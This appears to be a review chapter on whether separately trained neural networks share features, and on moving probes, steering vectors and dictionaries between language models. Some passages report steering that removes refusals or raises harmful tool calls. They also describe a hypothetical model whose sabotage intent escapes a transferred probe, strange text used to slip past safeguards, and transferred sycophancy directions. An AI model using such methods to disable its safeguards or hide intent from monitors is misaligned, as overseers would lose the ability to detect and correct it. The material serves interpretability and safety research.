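Arbitrary rotations are unlikely inside a transformer's small sub-networks because the nonlinear step there gives individual neurons a special role, but the lists of numbers passed from layer to layer have no such step.

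### The search for shared neurons

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes a search for matching neurons across eight vision models with different designs and training methods. Five analyse pictures and three generate them. The researchers had a generator produce 1,600 pictures, fed these to the other models, and recorded where in each picture every neuron was active. They kept a pair of neurons if each was among the other's five best matches by correlation. After they merged duplicates, about 50 shared concepts typically remained for a set of pictures. For photographs of people holding a tench, a kind of fish, these concepts included the person's head, hand and shirt, the fish, and skin tone.

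Some of these neurons affect the images a generator produces. When the researchers adjusted a generator's input to reduce one neuron's activity, beer disappeared from a glass. But neurons matched by correlation can respond to something other than the feature they seem to detect. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, two matched neurons were active where the tongue would have been, so they may respond to what usually surrounds a tongue.

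Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured the proportion of neurons that match across networks under favourable conditions. They compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activity correlated most strongly with it over 100 million tokens. They then repeated the search after randomly rotating each layer of the other copies, and subtracted the resulting correlation from the original one. They called a neuron universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5 across the other copies.

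About 1.2% of neurons passed the threshold in GPT-2 medium, 4.2% in GPT-2 small, and 1.3% in Pythia-160M, another small model. The threshold is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, but few neurons clearly matched even between these near-identical models. Those that did were usually easy to interpret. One was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active in medical texts. The matching neurons were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that respond to one specific thing.

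*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that universal neurons, which match across networks, become more common during training and mostly stay universal once they have matched. Switching them off changed the model's predictions far more than switching off all the other neurons. This result is surprising if the others make up well over nine tenths of the total, and it needs to be confirmed in other models.

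### Shared neurons in larger networks

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, examined whether the number of shared neurons changes with model size, using language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. The team, which included Alexei Efros, the critic of the Platonic hypothesis, paired models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia and OPT, and counted the pairs of neurons that were each other's best match.

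The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. Ten times as many neurons gave three to five times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match fell to between a third and a half of its earlier value. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend, so having more candidate neurons does not explain the growth. The counts aren't comparable with the GPT-2 percentages, because two neurons can be each other's best match without being strongly correlated.

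Dravid and colleagues explain the falling share by limited capacity. In their model, the usefulness of the r-th most useful feature is proportional to r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Each feature has a score s_r for how cleanly a single neuron represents it, and the scores must add up to no more than a budget proportional to N. Training maximises

Σ r^(−β) · log(1 + s_r).

Because of the logarithm, each further improvement to a clean feature helps less. The best allocation is s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features up to some rank r₀, and zero for the rest. This uses up the budget when r₀^β is proportional to N, so the number of cleanly represented features grows as N^(1/β). If β is 2, quadrupling the number of neurons only doubles the number of cleanly represented features. The remaining features share neurons, and each network can mix them differently.

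The power law in this result comes from the power law assumed for usefulness, so the match with the measured exponents is weak support. The model also predicts that matched neurons become more selective as networks grow, while the others do not, which is a better test. Dravid and colleagues found this in both language and vision models, using indirect measures of selectivity. In the Pythia family, matched neurons also shifted toward specialised material such as code and mathematics.

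One matched neuron in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters responds to JavaScript. The researchers used its activity alone to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of functions in several programming languages. The selection scored 0.98 on a measure that reaches 1 when a selection contains every JavaScript function and nothing else. A selection based on a neuron that also responded to JavaScript but had no counterpart in the other model scored 0.09, and a random selection scored 0.06.

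Larger networks have more neurons in common, but a growing majority of their neurons have no match in other networks. The features that these unmatched neurons help represent may still be shared as directions in activation space.

### Matching dictionaries after training

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared feature directions using sparse autoencoders trained separately on different models. They ran the same text through two models and paired each dictionary entry in one with the most strongly correlated entry in the other. They then removed pairs that mainly responded to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose five most activating tokens had no word in common, and cases where several entries had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

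Researchers tested whether the directions of paired features were arranged alike in two models, so that if "anger" lies near "fear" in one, it also does in the other. The usual similarity measures compare the arrangement of inputs instead. Between middle layers of Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. RSA was only 0.195, compared with less than 0.001 for shuffled pairs. SVCCA ignores linear stretching and RSA depends on distances, so the shared features span similar spaces but lie at rather different distances from one another.

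Some groups of related features matched especially well. In two small Pythia models, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA similarity score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Features for countries also matched between the Pythia models, but between two Gemma models their score of 0.39 was not significantly above the 0.17 for shuffled pairs.

The 20% is not an estimate of how many features the models share, since some of the discarded pairs may have been genuine matches for punctuation. The high SVCCA scores apply to a favourable selection, because the filter kept only pairs that responded to similar words.

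### How much of the mismatch comes from the autoencoder

An entry without a partner could represent something that only one model has learned, or it could result from how an autoencoder happened to divide up the representation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, separated these possibilities by comparing autoencoders that were trained on a single model and differed only in their random starting weights.

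The researchers paired the entries one to one, maximizing the average similarity between paired directions. They did this separately for the encoder, which reads a feature from the activations, and the decoder, which writes it back. They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. In Pythia-160M, two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries shared only 30%. Even with nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the entries in any one appeared in none of the others.

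Some entries with no close match in the second autoencoder were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A single dictionary can therefore miss features that training from a different random start would have found. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the training objective, which has many local optima. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the representation rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

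The proportion of entries that two dictionaries share depends on how researchers train them. It was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest entries, were less consistent than autoencoders that penalise the total strength of active entries. In earlier studies of autoencoders with this penalty on GPT-2, smaller dictionaries trained from different random starts shared over 90% of their entries. Another approach, cited by Paulo and Belrose, improved TopK autoencoders by training two together and rewarding them for agreeing.

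If two dictionaries for one model share only 30% of their entries, a similar figure for two models is not evidence that the models differ. But *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), which matched separately trained dictionaries by correlation, found closer matches within a model than between models. The median correlation between an entry and its best match was 0.77 for two dictionaries trained from different random starts on the same Qwen3 model, and 0.45 for dictionaries from different models. This gap suggests that part of the mismatch comes from the models themselves, or at least from how they encode their features. However, the 0.77 figure comes from a single pair of dictionaries, so its usual range is unknown.

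### Training one dictionary on several models

Researchers can avoid matching by training one dictionary for all the models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each dictionary entry refers to the same feature in every model. A crosscoder adds up the encoders' outputs to get a single list of active entries, and each decoder reconstructs its own model's activations from that list. A universal sparse autoencoder instead gets the list from one model's encoder, chosen at random for each batch of inputs, and every decoder uses it to reconstruct its own model's activations.

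A shared list of concepts can look consistent even when the models' separate encoders differ greatly. Dhimoila and colleagues measured how well interventions on a concept learned in one vision model carried over to the same entry in another. A crosscoder scored 0.794 when it used the combined list and 0.000 when each encoder worked alone. The universal autoencoder scored 0.435. The combined list could look consistent because it contained information from every model.

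The same study distinguishes translating between models from having the same concepts. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct one model's activations from another's translated well (0.728) but matched concepts poorly (0.217). Training for matching concepts had the opposite effect. Successful translation between models, such as the rotation of factual keys, therefore does not show that they divide their representations into the same features.

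SharedSAE is designed so that each encoder also works alone. Ognev and colleagues trained it on Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models with between one and two billion parameters. It has 32,768 entries, of which 128 are active at a time.

1. The four models split text into different tokens, so "1989" may be one token in one model and "198" and "9" in another. The procedure extends each model's stretch of text until all four cover the same characters, then takes the activations at the end of the stretch.
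2. Each model's encoder calculates a strength for every dictionary entry.
3. The procedure scales each model's list of strengths to the same length, adds the four lists, and selects the 128 highest totals. Without this scaling, Gemma's much larger activations gave it 93% of the vote.
4. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the 128 entries instead.
5. Each decoder reconstructs its own model's activations from that model's strengths for the selected entries. It must also reconstruct them from each other model's strengths, after an adjustment for scale.

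When each model selected its own entries, the shared dictionary explained on average 80.3% of the variance in its activations, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. On text held out from training, all four models independently selected the same 59 of 128 entries on average, compared with about 3 expected by chance. The median correlation between an entry's strengths in two models was 0.785, compared with 0.43 for separate dictionaries matched afterwards on the same text.

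Some shared entries are narrow. One responds to the word "free" in all four models. Two others both respond to "United", so the dictionary sometimes splits one concept between entries. Other shared entries are broader, such as one for favourable judgements that responds to "marvelous", "magnificent" and French expressions of praise.

Labels often carried over between models too. For each of 90 entries, the researchers had a separate label written from each model's most activating texts, and all four labels named the same concept in 88 cases. But they had chosen these entries from ones with wide use and high correlations. In a broader sample of 100 entries, only 10.6% of the tests of a label on a model met a strict standard of clarity. For separate dictionaries, the figure was 4% to 10%. Labels that met the standard in at least one model averaged 0.85 out of 1 for clarity across all four.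 Good labels can therefore be reused across models, but most entries don't have one.

Entries with the same label don't necessarily do the same thing in every model. Ognev and colleagues strengthened individual entries and listed the 30 tokens that became most likely. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19 for matched entries and zero for mismatched ones. The effects are clearly less alike than the labels, although the overlap understates the agreement because it doesn't count translations. For example, an entry for geological layers promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3.

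### Whether joint training finds shared features or imposes them

SharedSAE's training rewards the encoders for agreeing, so the method itself could have produced any agreement found afterwards. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training optimises two of their three criteria, namely whether models select the same entries and whether the strengths correlate. They treat the third, shared meaning, as separate because training never uses labels, but it isn't independent of the other two, because researchers write each label from the texts that most activate an entry. If those texts are the same in every model, the labels will agree too.

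The table compares median correlations when the models select entries together and when each selects alone. Having each model select alone removes one possible source of artificial agreement. SPARC is an earlier method with a shared dictionary.

| Dictionary | Selected together | Selected alone |
|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Universal autoencoder | not applicable | 0.00 |
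| Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards | not applicable | 0.43 |

SPARC scores best when its encoders use a common selection of entries, but its median score falls to zero when they are run separately. That zero overstates the failure, because rarely used entries dominate the median and the models do share a core of about 7,600 frequently used entries. Still, the comparison shows how much a common selection can inflate the scores. SharedSAE's 0.79 avoids this effect because each encoder receives only its own model's activations. For each entry, an encoder can do little more than take a weighted sum of those activations and ignore negative results, so the information behind a shared entry must be present in each model in a simple form.

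The models may not treat that information as one feature. In the example of the rotated networks, a joint dictionary could have one entry for animals and one for water, or one for "animal plus water" and another for "animal minus water". Both pairs are directions in both networks, and the networks would agree perfectly on either pair. Only the preference for few active entries favours the first pair. High agreement thus shows that the models share a space of directions, which the rotations already suggested, but which directions become entries depends on the autoencoder.

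Other tests give a rough idea of how much training contributes. In an earlier version of the experiment, the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70 when the researchers dropped the requirement to reconstruct the other models' activations. Rewarding agreement in this way therefore accounts for some of the correlation, but much of it remains without that requirement, although the models still had to select entries together during training. The researchers also compared the arrangement of decoder directions, which does not depend on which entries a model selects. RSA was 0.31, against zero for shuffled entries, so the arrangements are only loosely similar.

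The test with new models is harder to explain as an imposed result. Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary on three of the models, fixed the meaning of its entries, and then trained only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. Whichever model was left out, it reached about 97% to 98% of the performance of a dictionary trained on it alone, and its correlations with the others were as high as if it had been included from the start. A later Qwen model with a partly different architecture reached 97%. The existing entries cannot have adapted to a model that was absent when they formed. However, the new encoder learns by imitating the entries that the original models select, so this test too shows only that the features can be found in the new model, not that the model would be divided into the same features if it were analyzed alone.

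Including an untrained network among the new models would help, since some shared entries may reflect little more than which words are in the text. Training several shared dictionaries from different random starts would also show whether they end up with the same entries. Ognev and colleagues found that three such runs explained almost exactly the same amount of variance, but that can happen even when the dictionaries have different entries.

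All the models in these experiments are small, and the researchers examined only one layer of each, using English text. They compared models of similar size, so the experiments cannot show whether larger models share more of their dictionary features.

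## Whether findings about one model carry over to others

Researchers have used linear maps to transfer findings such as probes and steering vectors from one language model to another, most reliably between models of the same family. Probes are simple classifiers that detect a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's representations, and steering vectors are directions that researchers add to those representations to change the model's behaviour. Most successful transfers involve properties of text that both models process. There is much less evidence about goals or abilities that only one model has, and those matter most when a developer releases a new system.

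### What the inference requires

The argument that findings carry over has four premises:

- the two models share a representation;
- researchers can find a simple map between the two versions of it;
- the finding concerns the part that the models share;
- the finding keeps its meaning, and its effect on behaviour, after mapping.

Agreement on neighbours is the best-supported kind of convergence, but it is not enough to establish the first premise. Suppose model A places cat and dog at 0 and 1 on a line, parrot and canary at 10 and 11, and hammer and saw at 20 and 21. Model B leaves cat and dog in place but swaps the positions of the other two pairs. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models. A probe with a threshold at 15 separates animals from tools in A, but no threshold can do so in B, because the tools lie between the mammals and the birds.

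Different findings also need different kinds of similarity.

| Finding | What the second model must have |
|---|---|
| Probe | the same information, in a form that a linear map can recover |
| Feature label | a single direction that responds to the same inputs |
| Steering vector | a matching direction, and later layers that respond to it in the same way |
| Account of a computation | matching features, with matching connections between them |

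A probe and a steering vector also change differently under the same map. Suppose two models' representations of one input, h_A and h_B, are related by h_B = M·h_A, where M is an invertible matrix. A probe with weights w computes w·h_A. To compute the same number from h_B, the probe must have the weights (M⁻¹)ᵀw. A steering vector v becomes Mv. The two formulas agree if M is a rotation. But if M stretches the first dimension by ten and leaves the second alone, the direction (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1) as a probe and (10, 1) as a steering vector. The cosine similarity of these two is only 0.2. A probe that works in a second model therefore doesn't show that adding its direction would steer that model.

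### Moving findings within a family

An early example is *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023), which transferred a steering method learned on GPT-2 large to models with 124 million to 6 billion parameters. It used a linear map between the models' word embeddings, the lists of numbers they store for individual words. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) used a similar map to transfer steering vectors. They fitted it on the output embeddings of 100,000 tokens, without running either model on any text. Vectors from Llama 3 models with one and three billion parameters then changed the eight-billion-parameter model's answers to multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct. In most cases the effect resembled that of the larger model's own vectors.

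Their explanation is that each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so a direction that favours certain words at the output can still do so when researchers add it several layers earlier. For example, the tokens closest to one reversed vector for short-sighted choices included "wait" and "delay". Some of these transfers may therefore require the models to share only representations of words, not of a disposition.

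The output lists of Gemma 2 models were much less alike than those of other families, but two other groups still moved steering vectors between Gemma 2 models by mapping one model's internal representations to the other's. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that a linear map plus a shift connects any two models that share a tokenizer and training data. They fitted such a map on ten million tokens of text and used it to transfer a vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. The transferred vector worked about as well as the receiving model's own, both from the two-billion-parameter model to the nine-billion-parameter one and in reverse, though each average came from only 15 responses. They leave open whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion. They note that a concurrent study by Oozeer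 and colleagues relied mainly on a nonlinear map and had mixed or negative results with linear ones.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of findings in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, using pairs of smaller and larger models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. For each pair, they fitted one map in each direction on ordinary web text, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other.

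On eight classification tasks, probes trained on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model were on average about as accurate on the mapped representations of a 160-million-parameter model as probes trained directly on that model. Steering vectors transferred less consistently. A vector from one Gemma 2 model could make the other reply in a language such as French without any instruction to do so. Transferred vectors worked about as well as the receiving model's own for some languages but hardly worked for others. Transfer was generally better for more common languages and weaker for vectors meant to control the format of an answer.

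A sparse autoencoder from the smaller model was a poor substitute for one trained on the larger model, because it could use only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. But it was a good starting point for further training. In the Pythia pair, starting from it took 30% to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance, including the computation used to fit the map.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether three features kept their role in the network's computation when mapped from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Two of them write large values into directions that barely affect the choice of the next token, and they did so in both models. The third, in GPT-2 small, switches off part of a later attention module by making it attend to the start of the text. They found a part of GPT-2 medium where the mapped feature had the same effect, but it had the opposite effect elsewhere in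 that model. Of all these tests, this one comes closest to transferring an account of a computation, but it covers only three features.

### A safety direction in larger models

Language models that can operate software sometimes refuse a harmful request in words while also proposing the command, or tool call, that would carry it out. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied this behaviour by giving a small model 35 scenarios in five languages and recording how often it proposed a harmful call. They then averaged the model's representations of the scenarios, weighting each by how far the scenario's rate of harmful calls was above or below the average for that language. This gave a direction associated with harmful calls.

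They used only harmless inputs to fit a map to a larger model from the same family, then used the map to transfer the direction. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of responses with a harmful call on 40 other scenarios. "Own direction" means a direction they computed from the larger model itself.

| Larger model | Transferred direction added | Own direction added | Transferred direction subtracted |
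|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +76.01 | +0.88 | not applied |
| Ministral-3-14B | +3.62 | +7.38 | −7.65 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +27.50 | +76.82 | −35.15 |

The researchers did not subtract the direction in Qwen because Qwen had proposed no relevant calls in the scenarios used to set the strength. They chose each strength separately, and applied Llama's own direction at twice the strength of the transferred one.

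The Qwen result suggests an advantage of starting from another model. Researchers need examples of a behaviour to find its direction, and a well-trained large model may produce too few. A smaller or less carefully trained model could produce more.

The Llama result is harder to interpret. When Bonás and colleagues shuffled the labels that marked harmful behaviour, the resulting direction raised harmful calls by 46.50 points, more than the transferred direction did. Random directions changed the rate by at most 1.63 points. A direction from shuffled labels still combines the model's representations of such scenarios, so pushing Llama along any direction in which these representations vary may be enough to cause harmful calls. The reduction in Llama also ranged from 12.38 to 38.62 points, depending on which language model judged the responses.

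### One interface for several families

The number of separate maps grows quickly as models are added, and ten models would need 90 to cover every pair in both directions. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) instead connects each model once to a common 3,072-dimensional space. Each model has its own linear encoder into the space and linear decoder out of it, and all models share two small nonlinear networks.

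They trained the system on matched text from four models of different families (Llama 3.2, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3). They trained it to recover each model's representation from the common space, using either that model's own encoding or the other models' encodings, and to place different models' encodings of the same text close together. They then froze everything and added a fifth model, OLMo 2, by fitting only its encoder and decoder. This step used unlabeled text, with the average encoding of the four original models as the target.

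Three kinds of tools then worked on OLMo 2 without retraining.

- **Probes.** For nine properties, including toxicity, sentiment and mathematical content, the researchers trained one probe on the four original models together. The probes' average score on OLMo 2 was 0.959, compared with 0.966 on the original models. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.
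- **A sparse autoencoder.** On the same text, OLMo 2 and an original model typically shared about 24 of their 32 most active dictionary entries.
- **An interpreter.** Other researchers had built a system that describes the representations of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, in words. Kim and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell from a description which of the nine properties a text came from. It was right 95% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B itself, 88% to 94% for the four original models and 85% for OLMo 2.

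Nearly all of OLMo 2's shortfall on the interpreter came from sentiment, where the classifier recognised only 6% of the texts. But the sentiment probe scored 0.968 on OLMo 2, so the information had reached the common space and was lost either in the transfer to Qwen2.5-7B or when it was described. Success with one tool therefore does not guarantee success with another.

Adding a model to the interface takes little data. For OLMo 2, 10,000 matched positions in text were enough to make its encodings match the other models' almost perfectly. Ten more models, with up to 14.8 billion parameters, also joined, though all came from the same developers' model lines as the original four.

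These figures apply only to models that passed an initial test. Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between each of nine candidates and a Llama model, then used it to find the matching text among 4,096. This worked at least 98.6% of the time for four candidates. It worked at most 4.7% of the time for the other five, from the Phi, Gemma 3, Mistral, Yi and Apertus families, so the researchers excluded them. The same four passed when Qwen3 replaced Llama as the reference.

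A model that fails the test may still represent text in a similar way. Ognev and colleagues included a smaller Gemma 3 model in their shared dictionary, so a different method might work for the excluded models. But a safety team that relied on this interface would have had no tools for more than half of the candidate models.

### Where transfer fails and what it costs

Zhang and Xin's earlier attempt to pass reasoning between two Pythia models failed despite a cosine similarity of 0.97. One reason was that the mapped vectors were about 80 times shorter than the larger model's own. Correcting their length raised accuracy only from 0.25% to 0.76%, compared with 8.8% without intervention, so their direction must also have been wrong in a way that mattered.

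However, the smaller model may have contained little useful information. Giving the larger model the smaller one's written notes in place of the original text didn't help either, with an accuracy of 8.3%. The collapse after replacement is therefore better evidence against the map than the lack of improvement is.

The choice of layer also matters. In *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), a linear map between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B produced usable answers only near the models' final layers. Kim and colleagues got good results halfway through their models, but most of their tests were less demanding than having a model generate answers from mapped representations, as in *Ventriloquist LLMs*. Those tests checked whether texts matched, whether probes worked and whether a model could predict one next token.

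A map may also work less well on unusual inputs, because researchers normally fit it on ordinary text. Wu and Khosla found that language models are most alike on natural sentences. Similarity fell to 0.38 for lists of unrelated words, 0.34 for sentences with invented words and 0.31 for lists of invented words. This is a problem for a misuse detector transferred between models, since some attackers use scrambled or otherwise strange text to get past safeguards.

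Most of these methods also require the new model's activations, which outside researchers usually cannot record in the most capable systems. Bonás and colleagues also had to check how the new, larger model responded in order to set the strength of the intervention.

### What models do not share

The main objection is that the third premise may fail in the cases where safety researchers need it to hold. A model's goals may come from training that other models did not have, and a dangerous ability may exist only in the largest model. However similar two models are, researchers cannot use that similarity to learn about the parts that differ.

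A probe transferred from an older model to a new one can miss something that only the new model represents. Suppose the new model independently represents the topic of a conversation, t, and whether it intends to sabotage the task, g, while the older model represents only t. The best linear map from the new model to the old one is then 1·t + 0·g. Any probe transferred through this map gives g a weight of zero, so its reading is the same whether or not the new model intends sabotage.

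A linear map from a smaller model to a larger one cannot reach every dimension of the larger model. The two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model has 2,304 dimensions in each layer and the nine-billion-parameter model has 3,584, so a linear map from the first to the second misses at least 1,280 dimensions, more than a third of the total. The same limit applies when a model is wider than the shared space it is mapped into. In the common space of Kim and colleagues, the three-billion-parameter Llama model kept 98% of its variance after encoding and decoding, but Qwen3-14B kept only 59%. Qwen3-14B's broad behavioural categories still matched those of the other models, so tests based on those categories would not have revealed the loss.

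Chen and colleagues found a related pattern when they transferred individual features from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Features that respond to structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for meanings, such as food or animals, tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The researchers suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings. If so, transfer from small models will be weakest for specialised knowledge, which includes most dangerous knowledge.

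Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked directly for differences between models from different families. They trained a joint dictionary in which some entries serve both models and others belong to only one. An entry reserved for the first model cannot help reconstruct the second model's activations, so training does not push it toward representing a shared feature.

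In a comparison of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen had a feature for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and Llama had one for claims of American superiority. Strengthening the Qwen feature made the model produce propaganda about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and weakening it made the model answer more truthfully. In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had one feature that made it identify itself as ChatGPT and another that made it refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening the copyright feature made the model cite copyright when refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

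To check that these features belonged to only one model, the researchers fitted a separate linear map between the models and used it to transfer each feature's direction from one to the other. They then steered both models and had a language model compare the results. Every feature named here received the highest possible score for exclusivity, which means the mapped direction did not reproduce the original effect.

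These examples fit the objection well, because each concerns how a developer's model behaves rather than what a text contains. They seem to come from later training, though Jiralerspong and Bricken do not claim to know their origin. The researchers also warn against concluding that the other model lacks the concept. Llama may well represent the Communist Party's positions without having a single direction that produces the same effect.

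The same dictionary supports transfer for other behaviours. Jiralerspong and Bricken took directions for sycophantic, evil and hallucinating behaviour from Llama, rebuilt them from the shared entries and applied them to Qwen. The sycophancy direction made Qwen flatter users in much the same way as Llama. Some behavioural tendencies can therefore transfer between model families, including some that matter for safety.

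Kim and colleagues' probes for refusal and sycophancy scored 0.970 and 1.000 on OLMo 2, but these scores are weaker evidence of this kind than they appear. The probes detect properties of the text and show little about what the model is inclined to do. The refusal probe learned to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and the sycophancy probe learned to separate prompts that challenge an answer from prompts that do not. The OLMo 2 model was also a base model, without the later training that normally teaches a model to refuse.

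The parts of a model that don't match another model can also be useful. If most of a new model matches one that researchers have already studied, they could concentrate on the rest. Jiralerspong and Bricken did not know about the copyright feature before their comparison found it, so the method can reveal differences that nobody was looking for. They recommend it only as a first screen, because most of the features it found in only one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. It can also miss features. Across five training runs, it found the Communist Party feature every time, the American one in four runs, and narrower features about topics such as Taiwan in two or three.

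### Trask's case for optimism

Trask draws a much stronger conclusion from convergence. The argument starts from Plato's Key, which moved simple facts between language models with a rotation. Trask reasons that if researchers can locate a concept precisely enough to transplant it, concepts must have a stable, organised layout inside networks. Researchers should therefore be able to isolate particular capabilities, and developers could build models that are very good at useful tasks and bad at harmful ones. Trask also expects a public store of reusable components, a "Wikipedia for neurons".

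Part of this case exaggerates how similar the networks are. Trask writes that networks are converging on the same neurons and that 99.99% of training may go into reproducing existing ones. Plato's Key moved whole representations rather than neurons, and fewer than half of the swaps worked. Clearly matching neurons are rare even between near-identical copies of GPT-2. However, the argument does not depend on the claim about neurons, because probes and steering vectors require only shared directions.

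Researchers can move a representation, which is a list of numbers, between models without understanding it, but to isolate a capability they must know which directions it depends on and what else depends on those directions.

There is some evidence that researchers can do this in particular cases. Bonás and colleagues' interventions changed accuracy on legitimate tool use by −2.84 to +1.20 points, though the researchers chose the intervention strengths partly to avoid damage and tested this accuracy only in English. When Jiralerspong and Bricken weakened GPT-OSS-20B's copyright feature, the model stopped refusing but usually invented the text it was asked for. The feature controlled the refusal but did not give access to the copyrighted material, so a label such as "copyright" would have been too broad.

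The interface built by Kim and colleagues supports Trask's view better than Plato's Key does, because it reuses tools that researchers already apply to models. It also resembles the public store that Trask predicts, at least for compatible models. The interface reduces the work of applying a tool to each new model, but someone must still build the tool and check it on the first one, and a wrong feature label would spread to every model that joins the interface.

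## Whether shared features are ones humans recognise

A feature label that works in many models is useful only if people understand it. People might also share the representations that many networks have in common, in which case convergence would help with understanding features as well as transferring labels between models. Evidence from vision models gives this idea some support, because people find features that recur across models easier to name than those found in only one. But the features people cannot name matter just as much to how each model arranges its inputs.

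### Shared, translatable and simple

A feature can have any of three properties without having the others.

| Property | Meaning | How researchers can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Separately trained models represent the feature | Match features across models |
| Translatable | Some function turns the feature into a concept that people have or can learn | Ask people to name it, or use it to predict their judgements |
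| Simple | A person can follow that function and how the model uses the feature | Ask people to predict the model's behaviour from an explanation |

A feature can be translatable into human terms without being shared between networks. The feature that made GPT-OSS-20B identify itself as ChatGPT was easy to label but had no such effect in another model. A feature can also be translatable without being simple. Suppose a program with a million parameters can read "this patient has early diabetes" from a network's activations without error. A doctor could use the result but would have to trust the program, because they could not follow the translation. Networks may also share features for which people have no concept.

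### The argument from a common world

The natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, is a theoretical version of the optimistic argument that people and networks will share concepts because they learn from the same world.

Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* starts from the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but to predict how it will warm a distant thermometer, we need little more than its temperature. Under the hypothesis, such summaries are also the concepts people typically use, and a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones. If this is true, Wentworth expects AI alignment to be much easier.

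*Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of this work, distinguishes the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the Redundant Information Hypothesis, a particular mathematical description of those abstractions. Minds could therefore share concepts even if that description is wrong.

### When one agent's concept must be a function of another's

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity it infers but doesn't observe directly. Alice's variable Λ_A and Bob's Λ_B may be very different. The theorem gives the conditions under which Λ_A must be a function of Λ_B, whatever variable Bob uses.

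Both variables must account for the whole connection between the observations, a condition known as mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

For someone who knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂. The guarantee then holds if and only if Alice's variable also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observation alone is enough to work it out:

Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂.

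Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both conditions a natural latent. The conditions are sufficient because all the information that X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's variable. Each observation reveals Λ_A, so Λ_A is part of that common information, and Bob's variable must determine it. The conditions are also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ itself as a latent variable. X₁ satisfies mediation trivially, since knowing X₁ leaves nothing more to learn from it. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so X₁ must reveal Λ_A, and by the same argument, so must X₂.

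Suppose Alice and Bob toss a coin from a bag in which half the coins land heads 80% of the time and the other half 20%. The observations are two batches of 1,000 tosses, and Alice's latent variable is the type of coin. For a given type, the batches are independent, so mediation holds. Redundancy holds almost exactly, because each batch will contain either about 800 heads or about 200. Bob's latent variable might be the coin's type or the complete record of the first batch. Anyone could work out the type from either variable.

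If each batch is a single toss, redundancy fails, because one toss leaves 0.72 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty about the coin's type. Bob could ignore types, remember the first toss, and expect the second to match it 68% of the time. He would make the same predictions about the two tosses as Alice's theory does, but nobody could recover the coin's type from what he remembers.

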